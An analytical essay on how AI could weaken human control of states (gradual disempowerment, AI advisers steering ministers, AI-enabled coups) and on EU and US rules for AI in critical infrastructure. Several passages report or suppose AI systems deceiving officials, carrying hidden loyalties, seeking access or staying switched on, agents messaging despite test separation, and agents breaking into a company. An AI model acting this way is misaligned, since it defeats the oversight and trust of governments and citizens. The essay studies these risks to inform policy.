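States look after people partly because voters can remove a government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think another reason may matter even more, which is that a state needs people to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army. Their argument about states goes roughly like this:

1. States serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
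2. AI could do much of that work and generate much of the taxable income.
3. Rivalry with other states and the wish to save money will push governments to use AI in this way, even if nobody intends to weaken citizens.
4. States would therefore have less reason to serve people, and people would have fewer ways to make them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that taxes on people's work and spending supply €80 of every €100 a state collects. If a tenth of the population stops working and spending in protest, the state loses about €8 of every €100. If AI companies later supply €75 and people only €25, the same protest costs the state €2.50. The protesters have the same rights as before, but the government loses less money by ignoring them.

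People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If people direct €60 of the €100 spent in an economy today and €90 of the €900 spent later, they can buy 50% more, but their share of the spending has fallen from 60% to 10%. In government, politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs.

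Voters could choose to tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that paid every household's income would have more power over its citizens than when they earn their own living. It could, for example, threaten to delay payments to a rebellious region. The danger is real, but millions of pensioners already live on state payments, and in many democracies politicians are afraid to annoy them. People who depend on the state can keep their political power as long as elections still work.

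Kulveit and colleagues support their first premise with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. But Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because its elections and courts were well established before the oil arrived. The United Arab Emirates has also relied on oil and has no personal income tax, yet its government works hard on its services and reports high satisfaction with the most important ones. This is good evidence that a state can serve people well without needing their taxes, but not that they have much influence over it, since people can be happy with a passport office without having any say in who runs it.

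Robodebt also does not fit the first premise well. The state depended on the officials who doubted the debts, but they could not stop the scheme. Two benefit recipients with hardly any economic power helped to end it by going to court. Legal rights protected people better than the state's need for their labour did. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this protection relied on human judges, and that AI may come to interpret laws and even decide cases.

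The second premise is a forecast. The paper's own figures show that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The paper proposes tracking that share, along with AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. If workers' share fell steadily and the other measures rose, the argument would be much stronger.

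Handing work to an AI is different from permanently losing control, which happens only when people have no realistic way to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the two by whether people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, protective relays have disconnected power lines without anyone's approval for decades, but engineers can still change their settings.

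Kulveit and colleagues think people may fail to keep the ability to reverse course because each system weakens the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that increase their profits further. Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more people lose by a limit, the more reason they have to get round it, and a country that accepted the loss alone might fall behind one that did not. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

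The argument gives a good reason to expect pressure in one direction. It gives much weaker reasons to expect that every country would yield to that pressure and none could reverse course, which permanent disempowerment of humanity would require.

### The Chancellor Trap

A ruler could lose power much sooner than that, while people still did most of the work and paid most of the taxes. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems with the ministers and secretaries who handled the paperwork of Chinese emperors. The emperor had the right to decide, but others controlled what he read and what he signed. As an argument about AI, it has four steps:

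1. A ruler can't read everything, so someone or something has to select the information and draft the decisions.
2. Checking a draft against the full record takes far more effort than approving it.
3. The ruler therefore approves most drafts as they stand.
4. Power passes to whoever or whatever selects and drafts, although the ruler still signs.

Niu's example of drafting comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, and soon had more documents than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer, and approving was much less work. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging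 anything, because a famine report that arrived after he had approved a military campaign played no part in that decision.

Many AI assistants select documents in a way that could have the same effect. Suppose a minister asks about closing rural clinics, and her ministry holds 400 relevant reports. The software converts her question and each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then passes the ten reports with the numbers closest to the question's to the language model. A study of slow ambulances that barely mentions clinics might rank eleventh and be left out of the answer without anyone intending to censor it. The minister would have no way to notice.

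The second premise is easy to believe because checking a draft can take much longer than approving it. Suppose the minister gets 40 drafts a day and needs two minutes to approve each one, but three hours to check it against the record. Approving them all would take 80 minutes, and checking them all would take 120 hours. If she checks one draft a day at random, and two of each day's 40 contain a serious mistake, she will find a mistaken draft about once every 20 working days and sign the rest.

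A sceptic would say that human advisers also filter information and write drafts, so an AI changes little. Ministers have always coped by listening to rivals, reading newspapers and sometimes visiting clinics. An AI might even help, since a second system could criticise the first one's draft at almost no cost. This is the best objection to the argument, but its strength depends on whether the ministry pays for a second system with different sources or lets all its advisers rely on the same ten reports.

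Niu also blends flattery with steering, two problems that would have opposite effects on power. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court, called it a horse and later punished the officials who had called it a deer. Niu compares the officials' fear with the training of language models on human approval, which can lead the models to agree with users who are wrong. But an AI that flatters a minister misinforms her without steering her. The Tang eunuchs, by contrast, steered the emperor towards their own priorities. An AI could gain similar influence through a bias in how it selects information, and so could the supplier or official who chose its sources.

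The cases give the third premise mixed support. The Wisconsin judge who received risk scores set bail almost exactly as before, perhaps because the judge also heard from lawyers and had long experience of similar cases. A minister who knows a subject only through a summary has much less other information to weigh against it. The drafting mechanism does work when people write the drafts, since the proposal for Robodebt reached Australia's Cabinet without any mention of averaging. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor would be in the chancellor's position if ministers saw only its final recommendations.

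### Fewer scandals or fewer failures?

Niu expects a government with smooth digital procedures to absorb its failures before the public hears of them, and looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu compared each country's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates a government's online services from 0 to 1, with whether a public database of AI incidents recorded anything in that country the following year. The method compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

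When a country's index rose by 0.1, the chance of a recorded incident was about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about 21 points lower to one point higher, so there may be no effect. In a second model, the same rise was associated with roughly half the odds of a recorded incident, and the result was narrowly statistically significant. But that model excludes countries that had incidents in every year or in none, which left six countries and 48 observations.

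The index did not predict the rate of incidents per inhabitant. Niu takes this to mean that digital government affects whether any failures become public, rather than how many there are once they do. However, the published results list the same 80 observations for the rate as for the first model, so it is unclear whether the years without incidents were left out. If they were included, the lack of an effect counts against Niu's explanation.

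A better-run government may also simply have fewer failures. Niu admits the data cannot rule this out. Suppose two ministries each decide 1,000 cases. The first makes 100 mistakes, and newspapers report 2% of them. The second makes 20, and newspapers report 10%. Each ministry has two scandals, although the first makes five times as many mistakes. Auditors could detect the difference by rechecking 100 random cases from each ministry. They should find about ten mistakes in the first and two in the second. Counting scandals can't show this difference, even with data from many more countries.

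The database also covers more than the theory does. It includes failures by private companies, such as an accident involving a self-driving car, and a government's online benefit forms seem unlikely to keep such failures out of the news.

Niu cites Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as cases in which harm built up quietly behind an efficient administration. However, newspapers were reporting wrong debts from Robodebt within months of its full launch. The government knew about the complaints and carried on, so more publicity about failures would have solved only part of the problem.

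Niu's proposed remedies would help even if the statistics proved useless. The most original is a record of what the system left out. For the minister's question about clinics, it would list the reports that the software found and rejected, with a reason for each, so that an auditor could see whether studies of ambulances were always left out. Niu also wants compulsory pauses before important approvals, a safety team that does not answer to the people improving the system's scores, and a written counterargument to every major recommendation. These measures all take time, which is a drawback for a government that bought the AI to work faster.

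### Coups with fewer people

The Chancellor Trap catches a ruler who would like to stay in charge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a leader who does stay in charge and uses AI to escape everybody else's control:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it illegally, needs the help of many soldiers and officials.
2. Some of them may refuse, resign or warn others.
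3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work and obey only the leader.
4. A small group could therefore take power that it could not have taken with human staff.

The size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. If AI reduces the number of people to three, it is

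0.9³ ≈ 0.73

or 73%. Real conspirators choose their friends and influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but removing 17 people who might object clearly helps the plotters.

The AI could be openly loyal to a head of state who insisted on it, or secretly loyal to someone who had tampered with its training. A few people could also gain exclusive access to a system much better than anything their opponents have. Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police sometimes refuse to act against the population they come from, and that automated forces would remove this check on repression.

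The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which describes AI that does not yet exist. Today's armies are made up of armed people, who would notice if a president began to replace them. Parliaments, courts and opposition parties could have capable AI too. Developers can also train models to refuse such work and check them for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. These are good reasons to think the danger is avoidable, but the precautions only help if people take them before a would-be dictator controls the systems.

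Leaders who use AI to stage a coup might also lose control of the coup. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that such leaders would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its makers did not intend, it could keep the power for itself.

None of the cases comes close to a coup, and in none of them does an AI command police or soldiers. Robodebt modestly supports the second premise, because automation meant that an officer with doubts had nothing to refuse. Even then, the government obeyed the courts when it lost.

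### The good adviser in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a fictional account of the next few years. A company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. Officials come to rely on increasingly capable systems for advice. In the worse of the story's two endings, the AI is deceiving those officials.

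The better ending of AI 2027 is more relevant to advice. According to the scenario's summary, a superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials and gives them "extremely good advice to further their own goals". The committee mostly uses its power well, and prosperity follows. But everyone outside the committee depends on its goodwill, because nobody else has an adviser good enough to oppose it. The public could therefore lose control even if an AI follows its instructions perfectly.

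A scenario can show that events fit together, but not that they are likely, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. The experiments on persuasion give little support to the idea that a minister could fall under an AI's influence, since the effect of one conversation mostly faded. However, those experiments tested much weaker systems than the one in the scenario.

### Two replies about speed

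Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think all this would take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of getting people to change how they work. Prospect describes some of their evidence. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it has often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

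According to O'Reilly, Narayanan does not think that AI capable of improving itself would be an exception, and he sees no need for extraordinary steps such as a pause in AI development. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and his co-author consider it premature to pass safety laws against catastrophes from far more advanced AI, because such laws would aim at the wrong targets. They argue that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

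The slow progress of Estonia's Bürokratt and grid operators' caution about using AI in daily operations both fit their account well. The UAE's April 2028 deadline will be a harder test of it.

Slow adoption gives good protection against AI that replaces a state's workforce but rather little against AI that shapes what its leaders think, because advice can spread much faster than authority to act. A ministry needs contracts, technical connections and legal permission before an AI can pay benefits, but a minister needs only a phone to ask for a chatbot's opinion, as Germany's digital minister often does.

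Narayanan may expect leaders to defer to AI eventually. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI systems. This is a reader's paraphrase and may be inaccurate, but if it is right, he and Kulveit's team differ more about when leaders will defer to AI than about whether they will. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that adoption is slow in fields where safety matters, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. A change that takes 40 years can still be very large. People would have more time to correct mistakes, but they could also forget how they managed before.

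Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that slow adoption of AI by governments is itself dangerous. If companies adopt AI quickly and the state does not, officials may be unable to understand or supervise what the companies are doing. After a crisis or a conspicuous failure, agencies that had hardly used AI might also panic and introduce it everywhere at once, with little time for testing and no staff who knew what to test. By then a few suppliers might dominate the market, and the government would have little bargaining power.

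Vaintrob argues that a constant delay can still mean a growing gap in capability. Suppose the capability of the best AI, measured in some suitable unit, doubles every year, and a ministry is always two years behind the companies it regulates. When the companies' systems are at 8, the ministry's are at 2, a difference of 6. A year later they are at 16 and 4, a difference of 12. The companies' systems are four times as capable in both years, though, so whether the ministry is worse off in the second year depends on the task. Being four times slower may be tolerable if both sides use AI to search the same accounts, but not if the ministry's system can't understand a new kind of transaction at all.

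Vaintrob's evidence is from early 2025 and covers only the United States. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies reported had more than doubled in a year. The figures show a gap in adoption, but they don't show that it has caused harm.

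Starting early does not by itself prevent a rush. The UAE's Cabinet, for example, set a two-year deadline before working out how ministries should govern the agents. Vaintrob accepts that hasty adoption is also dangerous, because it could give outsiders a way to influence the state or accustom officials to more automation than they can safely manage. Vaintrob therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down and favours measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, repairing old data systems and testing AI before important uses. This is more convincing than the case for speed alone, because a ministry with its own engineers can adopt good systems sooner and explain why it rejected others.

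### Whose consent matters

An AI could coordinate a country's systems without everyone's consent, because a leader, an institution and the public can each consent without the others. A president may like an AI adviser that her civil servants distrust. A ministry may adopt a system that its minister has never looked at. Voters may not know about either the adviser or the system.

In the UAE, the Cabinet's order bound every federal body, whatever its staff thought. In Estonia, people publicly criticized the proposal to register AI agents while it was still a bill, so opponents had a chance to change it. Robodebt needed almost no consent from the people it affected, since those who never replied to the letter could still end up with a debt.

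People can also agree to each part of an arrangement without agreeing to the whole. Suppose five ministries independently choose the same AI adviser because it is good and cheap. Each minister has consented to its use in her own ministry, but nobody has consented to one system advising all five. No parliament has debated that arrangement either, although it has larger consequences than any of the separate choices.

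Consent to an AI system can also stop being meaningful once an institution depends on the system. A minister might accept an AI system while she has 300 officials who could do the work without it. Ten years later, her successor inherits the system and 20 officials, none of whom has ever done the work by hand. He can still formally refuse the AI's advice, but his institution has no practical way to do the work without it, so the AI's influence no longer depends on his consent.

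The arguments differ in whose agreement they require:

| Threat | Leader | Institution | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Agrees to many small steps | Agrees to many small steps | Has only to let it continue |
| Chancellor Trap | Agrees to receive help, not to lose power | Has to use the system | Not needed |
| AI-enabled coup | One willing leader may be enough | Not needed once AI can replace its staff | Not needed |
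| AI that takes access for itself | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Niu thinks modern rulers often enter the Chancellor Trap voluntarily, because they have too much to read and expect the system to make them more efficient. But this is voluntary only in a limited sense. The minister who asked about rural clinics agreed to use the system to save time, and she might have refused if someone had told her she was handing over her agenda.

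In the last row of the table, an AI might deceive people, use stolen login details or exploit a security flaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the usual reason an AI might do this. Extra resources, or staying switched on, can help with almost any task, so an AI could come to seek them even if they were not its final goal. Not every capable AI will necessarily behave this way. The agents that METR reported on in August 2026 exchanged messages during a test meant to keep them apart, which is a reason not to treat a lack of permission as a physical barrier. Running a country would require much more than that. Power stations need fuel, repairs and staff, and people who knew that a hostile system was in control could cut its cables. An AI that took access without consent would probably keep it longer if people did not notice, or could no longer manage without the AI.

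Coordination by advice almost always requires people who are willing to follow it, because advice does nothing until someone acts on it. But those people need not know that they are taking part in a larger plan. Before an AI can act on its own authority, somebody normally has to give it access, although a single person with the right powers may be enough. Willingness is not necessary for people to lose control.

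Cooperation between AI systems is even less essential to a loss of control. Separate agents in a government's energy and transport ministries must work together to carry out a joint plan, but the Chancellor Trap needs only one system, placed between a ruler and her files. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no two AI systems ever exchanged a message, because each employer and ministry could replace its staff with AI for its own reasons. Incompatible software would therefore hinder a useful national plan but do little to prevent either kind of loss of control.

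### Harm without a coordinating AI

A country could also suffer serious harm without any AI coordinating its systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists routes to disaster that need no hostile machine, including misuse by people, failures inside organisations and competition. Someone can do great damage with an AI that has very little independence and works exactly as its makers intended. Two rival companies may each shorten their safety tests because the other has done so, though both would prefer longer ones. Several agencies that bought the same model can all make the same mistake.

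Decisions that are each sensible can also add up to a disaster. Suppose ten hospitals each keep six spare nurses. Each then buys AI scheduling software, which correctly calculates that two are enough as long as the hospital can borrow from its neighbours. This works well in an ordinary week. If one hospital is suddenly ten nurses short, it uses its own two and borrows eight of the 18 at the other hospitals.

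Then flu leaves each of the ten hospitals five nurses short. Together they need 50 spare nurses but have only 20, down from 60. The ten systems never communicated, and each gave its own hospital good advice for the conditions it had seen. A regulator looking for an AI in charge of the hospitals would find none, and every manager could show that she had approved the new rota herself. To see the problem in time, someone would have had to count the spare nurses in all ten hospitals and ask what would happen if every hospital needed them in the same week.

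## Rules for AI in critical infrastructure

The ten hospitals' scheduling software would probably not be subject to the strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, the main binding law on AI in Europe. The Act, which entered into force in 2024, reserves those duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which it classifies by intended use. Calculating how many spare nurses a hospital needs is not a listed use. AI that helps run power, water or traffic can be high-risk, but usually only if it directly protects people or equipment.

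### What counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, public benefits, policing and the courts. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

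Point 2 of the annex covers AI intended as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's preamble, explains that failures there could endanger many lives and disrupt social and economic activity. Point 2 does not list payments, although the American list of critical sectors includes financial services.

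For an AI to count as high-risk, the draft guidelines also require that a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a city's water company and unregulated at a small one nearby. Operators do not have to tell suppliers whether they have this status, so a supplier may have to infer it from the operator's contract terms.

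The European Commission has also published draft examples. For electricity, a system that detects unusual grid data to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk. A system that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because the operators have other safeguards and a false warning does not cause an outage. But operators who had come to rely on the warnings could be unprepared for an outage the system missed.

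Another excluded system forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and traders and even disrupt the electricity supply, but it considers the link to harm too indirect. A July 2026 amendment to the Act makes this exclusion harder to defend. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for purposes such as efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

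The examples are also hard to reconcile. One excluded system detects unusual grid data for a human operator to check, which is very close to what the high-risk system does. Under the guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. A grid company's lawyers could defend classifying many AI systems that advise control-room operators as either high-risk or excluded.

### Oversight and a stop button

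Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
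- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Few laws mention automation bias by name. Article 14 does, but it only requires that people be able to remain aware of it, and a supplier might argue that a training video and an on-screen warning are enough. Neither would show how often officials accept a wrong recommendation. An office could find out by putting known errors into a drill, but Article 14 does not require such a drill.

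A stop button can halt a factory robot mid-movement, but a grid needs voltage control every second. An AI that controls the voltage can be stopped safely only if something else takes over, such as controllers with fixed rules. An override would also have come too late in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably insist on limits set in advance for an AI that acts within seconds.

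The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for cutting off a district's electricity or stopping someone's benefits.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same product a month later.

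### A grid controller, a benefits system and an adviser

A learning system that switched a grid company's reactors, the coils that lower voltage, would directly protect the grid, so the Act would class it as high-risk if the company was a designated critical entity. The supplier would then have to build in ways for people to oversee the system, and the company would have to assign trained people with the authority to intervene. The company would also have to suspend the system if it had reason to think using it was dangerous. Controllers that only follow rules written by people, like those that helped Sweden in 2022, generally do not count as AI under the Act.

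The company would not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must identify who could be harmed and how they would respond, and then notify a regulator. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* explains that this duty excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. The July amendment kept this exception and changed only how bodies can reuse data protection assessments and fill in a questionnaire.

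The exception is easier to justify for a voltage controller, which makes no decisions about individuals, than for software that chooses which district to disconnect first. That software might repeatedly choose a district where many people rely on medical equipment at home. An engineer could show that the grid had stayed stable every time without anyone having to check who lived there.

The Act imposes more duties for AI used in benefits decisions than for AI used in infrastructure. An AI that recommended whether Kadri, the invented applicant in Estonia, should get help with her rent would fall under point 5(a) of Annex III. The city would have to assess the risks to people like her, and she could ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affected her. The Act does not give people that right for infrastructure systems.

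The supplier could avoid high-risk status if the AI did only preparatory work. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that finds the relevant laws and internal guidelines for an official. A tool that recommends refusing Kadri does not qualify, even if an official signs the refusal. The supplier decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but cannot claim it for a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their behaviour.

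A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents. If one agent collects Kadri's records, another calculates her household income and a third drafts the decision, the draft guidelines treat all three as one system. This is sensible, because each agent could look harmless on its own.

The Act is aimed at learning systems, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt, which did serious harm by applying fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority's learning model would have been much more likely to count as high-risk.

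An AI that advises ministers has the widest influence of these systems but comes with the fewest legal duties. Annex III has no entry for advice on general policy, so an EU country could copy the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor without the system being classed as high-risk. The government would still have to help the system's users understand AI, but under the July amendment it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The developer of the underlying model might have separate duties.

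| | Grid controller | Benefits system | Adviser to ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Yes, at a designated critical entity | Yes | No |
| Human oversight under Article 14 | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Rights assessment under Article 27 | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes | No |

The rules can look odd because they classify an AI that recommends refusing one person's benefit as high-risk, but not one that persuades a minister to abolish the benefit for 100,000 people. The usual defence is that parliament and the press scrutinise a policy, whereas the decision to refuse one person, such as Kadri, may stay in a file. This defence holds if ministers publish their reasons and somebody else has the expertise to challenge them, but it is weaker if the opposition, the newspapers and the audit office all consult the same model.

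Coordination between agents can also fall outside the high-risk rules. The rule about linked agents applies only when the agents together serve a listed purpose. If agents in the energy, transport and finance ministries agreed on a joint plan for the winter, the plan itself would not count as a high-risk use under the Act. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and advice to ministers would be hard to fit into any of them.

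The law could require governments to record when an AI recommended a cabinet decision, which sources it used and whether ministers followed the recommendation. This would cost less and fit the problem better than classifying all official advice as high-risk. Such a broad classification would be a mistake, because a minister's assistant would then need the same paperwork for a summary of the morning's news as for a cabinet memo.

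### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The United States has relied more on advice. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It recommends responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society.

In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks, consider whether they need AI at all, test and govern it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. In April 2026, five countries published guidance on AI agents, which is also advisory.

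Such guidance can cover more than the EU's list. A control-room assistant that only makes recommendations may fall outside Annex III, but the 2025 guidance still gives its operator useful advice. Guidance is also much quicker to revise than a law. However, the operators in the greatest hurry to install AI are the most likely to ignore it. Guidance has more effect when insurers, regulators or courts treat it as the standard a careful company should meet.

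### Who can switch a system off

The operator can usually act first. For example, a benefits office can stop using an AI the same day if its staff know how to carry on without it. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also cut off access, perhaps because of a security problem, a payment dispute or an order from its government. It cannot do this as easily if the office runs an open model itself.

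The amended Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help needed to comply with the law. This requirement does not oblige a model's developer to keep the service running. A government that wants six months' notice before the service ends has to put that in the contract, and even then a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw might have good reason to act sooner.

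Regulators can restrict a system or order its withdrawal. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but national authorities supervise infrastructure systems under point 2. If one company used its own model to build both a grid controller and a benefits system, a national regulator would supervise the first and the AI Office the second, and both would have to act if the shared model had a fault.

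The AI Office can fine a company for each day it ignores an order, up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, that would be

0.05 × €200 million = €10 million a day

A threat of this size should make almost any supplier respond. It would be less useful against a foreign company willing to leave the European market, because leaving would itself cut off the offices that relied on the company.

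Courts can stop a system when everyone else refuses to, but they tend to be slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for five years after the first legal warning. Courts also protect suppliers. A company could contest a withdrawal order from the AI Office at the EU's Court of Justice, the only court that can review whether the office's decisions are legal.

In the United States, Cilluffo and Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, argue for a stronger power to suspend in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026). They want developers to show that a risky step is safe before taking it. If a developer cannot control the risks, they say a designated authority should be able to impose limits or a temporary suspension until independent evidence supports going ahead.

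The proposal also requires essential services to keep operating when an AI fails or someone has to disconnect it. Without this, a regulator might have to choose between leaving a faulty system on and stopping everyone's benefits. Britain could wind down Redbox fairly easily because officials had an alternative and could still write their own memos. Withdrawing an AI from an office that depended on it would be much harder.

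### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Pendleton and colleagues expect fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces workers, because fewer people will be there to notice a fault or take over. They warned in 2024 that much of daily life relied on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages since then have supported that warning. They think the current boom in AI investment can pay for making systems more resilient, though a company racing its competitors may prefer to spend the money on growth.

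Some Americans want the government to go further and designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, tests the idea against four criteria from CISA. These require that the sector is coherent, that its disruption could debilitate the country, that existing rules leave gaps, and that designation would bring useful cooperation.

The second criterion is probably the easiest to meet. The group argues that AI is already closely tied to other critical sectors, so one attack could affect many industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group also cites the concentration of leading AI companies and computing resources in the United States, and recent attacks on data centres. Designation would make federal resources available for protection, and the group wants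 CISA to lead the cybersecurity work.

It is more doubtful that the new sector's members belong together. The group's definition includes the developers of AI models, the data centres that run them and the makers of specialised hardware. These face different threats. Earthquakes and trade disputes can disrupt a chip factory, while thieves might copy a model developer's software. Data centres and telecommunications are already linked to existing critical sectors, so a new one could create administrative work without adding much protection. SC Media also expects that choosing a lead agency will be difficult, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy.

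Travis Rosiek, who works for the data security company Rubrik, supports designation in SC Media but worries about how the government would use it. He does not want it to slow the adoption of AI or produce rigid checklists that soon go out of date. He emphasises recovery over prevention, which is also good for a company that sells recovery products. His example, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, supports him all the same. They took 17,600 actions in about four and a half days, or

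17,600 ÷ (4.5 × 24) ≈ 163 an hour

A security team that reviewed one action a minute, day and night, would have fallen behind by about 100 actions every hour.

Designation could also make regulators hesitate to suspend a faulty model, if the government came to see the large AI companies as too important to interrupt. It would mainly help to keep AI running, but a benefits office also needs to cope when AI stops. The case for designation is stronger if other critical sectors must also show that they can work without AI for a while.

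### What it costs to have a way back

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group concerned with operational technology, wants resilience to be a central aim of American policy on AI security. Its November 2026 paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity.

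Jackson (2026) gives an economic reason in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will occasionally have accidents even if their operators are careful. A country that copes well with such accidents could gain more from AI in the long run than one that developed it first.

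Whether a particular backup is worth its price depends on a number nobody knows. Suppose that keeping trained staff and a simpler computer system costs a benefits agency €4 million a year. A long AI failure would cost €100 million without the backup and €30 million with it. The backup pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is above

€4 million ÷ (€100 million − €30 million) ≈ 5.7%

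The agency has never had a long AI failure, so it can argue for almost any percentage. It will also be tempted to leave the backup out of its plans, because including it makes the saving look much less impressive in a budget speech. If the AI saves €6 million a year in wages and the backup costs €4 million, the net saving is €2 million.

A backup that nobody has tried may not work, so the agency needs drills. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a day and can handle 1,050 with the AI but only 400 by hand. A one-day drill without the AI leaves 600 applications waiting, and at 50 extra a day the agency needs 12 working days to catch up. A monthly drill would keep it behind for more than half the year, delaying payments to people who need the money.

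The agency could instead have a tenth of its staff work by hand for a day. This would leave about 60 applications waiting, which the agency could clear in just over a day. If a different group did this each month, nearly everyone would get some practice within a year. But this would not show whether the whole agency could work by hand at once, so the agency should also hold a full drill occasionally, perhaps in a quiet week.

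A second supplier protects the agency if the first withdraws its model or goes bankrupt. However, the agency has to pay for two contracts and test every change in the benefit rules on both models. The second supplier may also give less protection than expected if both models run in the same cloud company's data centre, because one outage can stop both.

Running both models on every case takes more computing, but it shows officials where the models disagree. If the agency handles 200,000 cases a year and the models disagree on 3% of them, officials have 6,000 cases to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one full-time employee. This is little staff time for a check that also keeps an official in practice, though it cannot find the cases in which both models make the same mistake.

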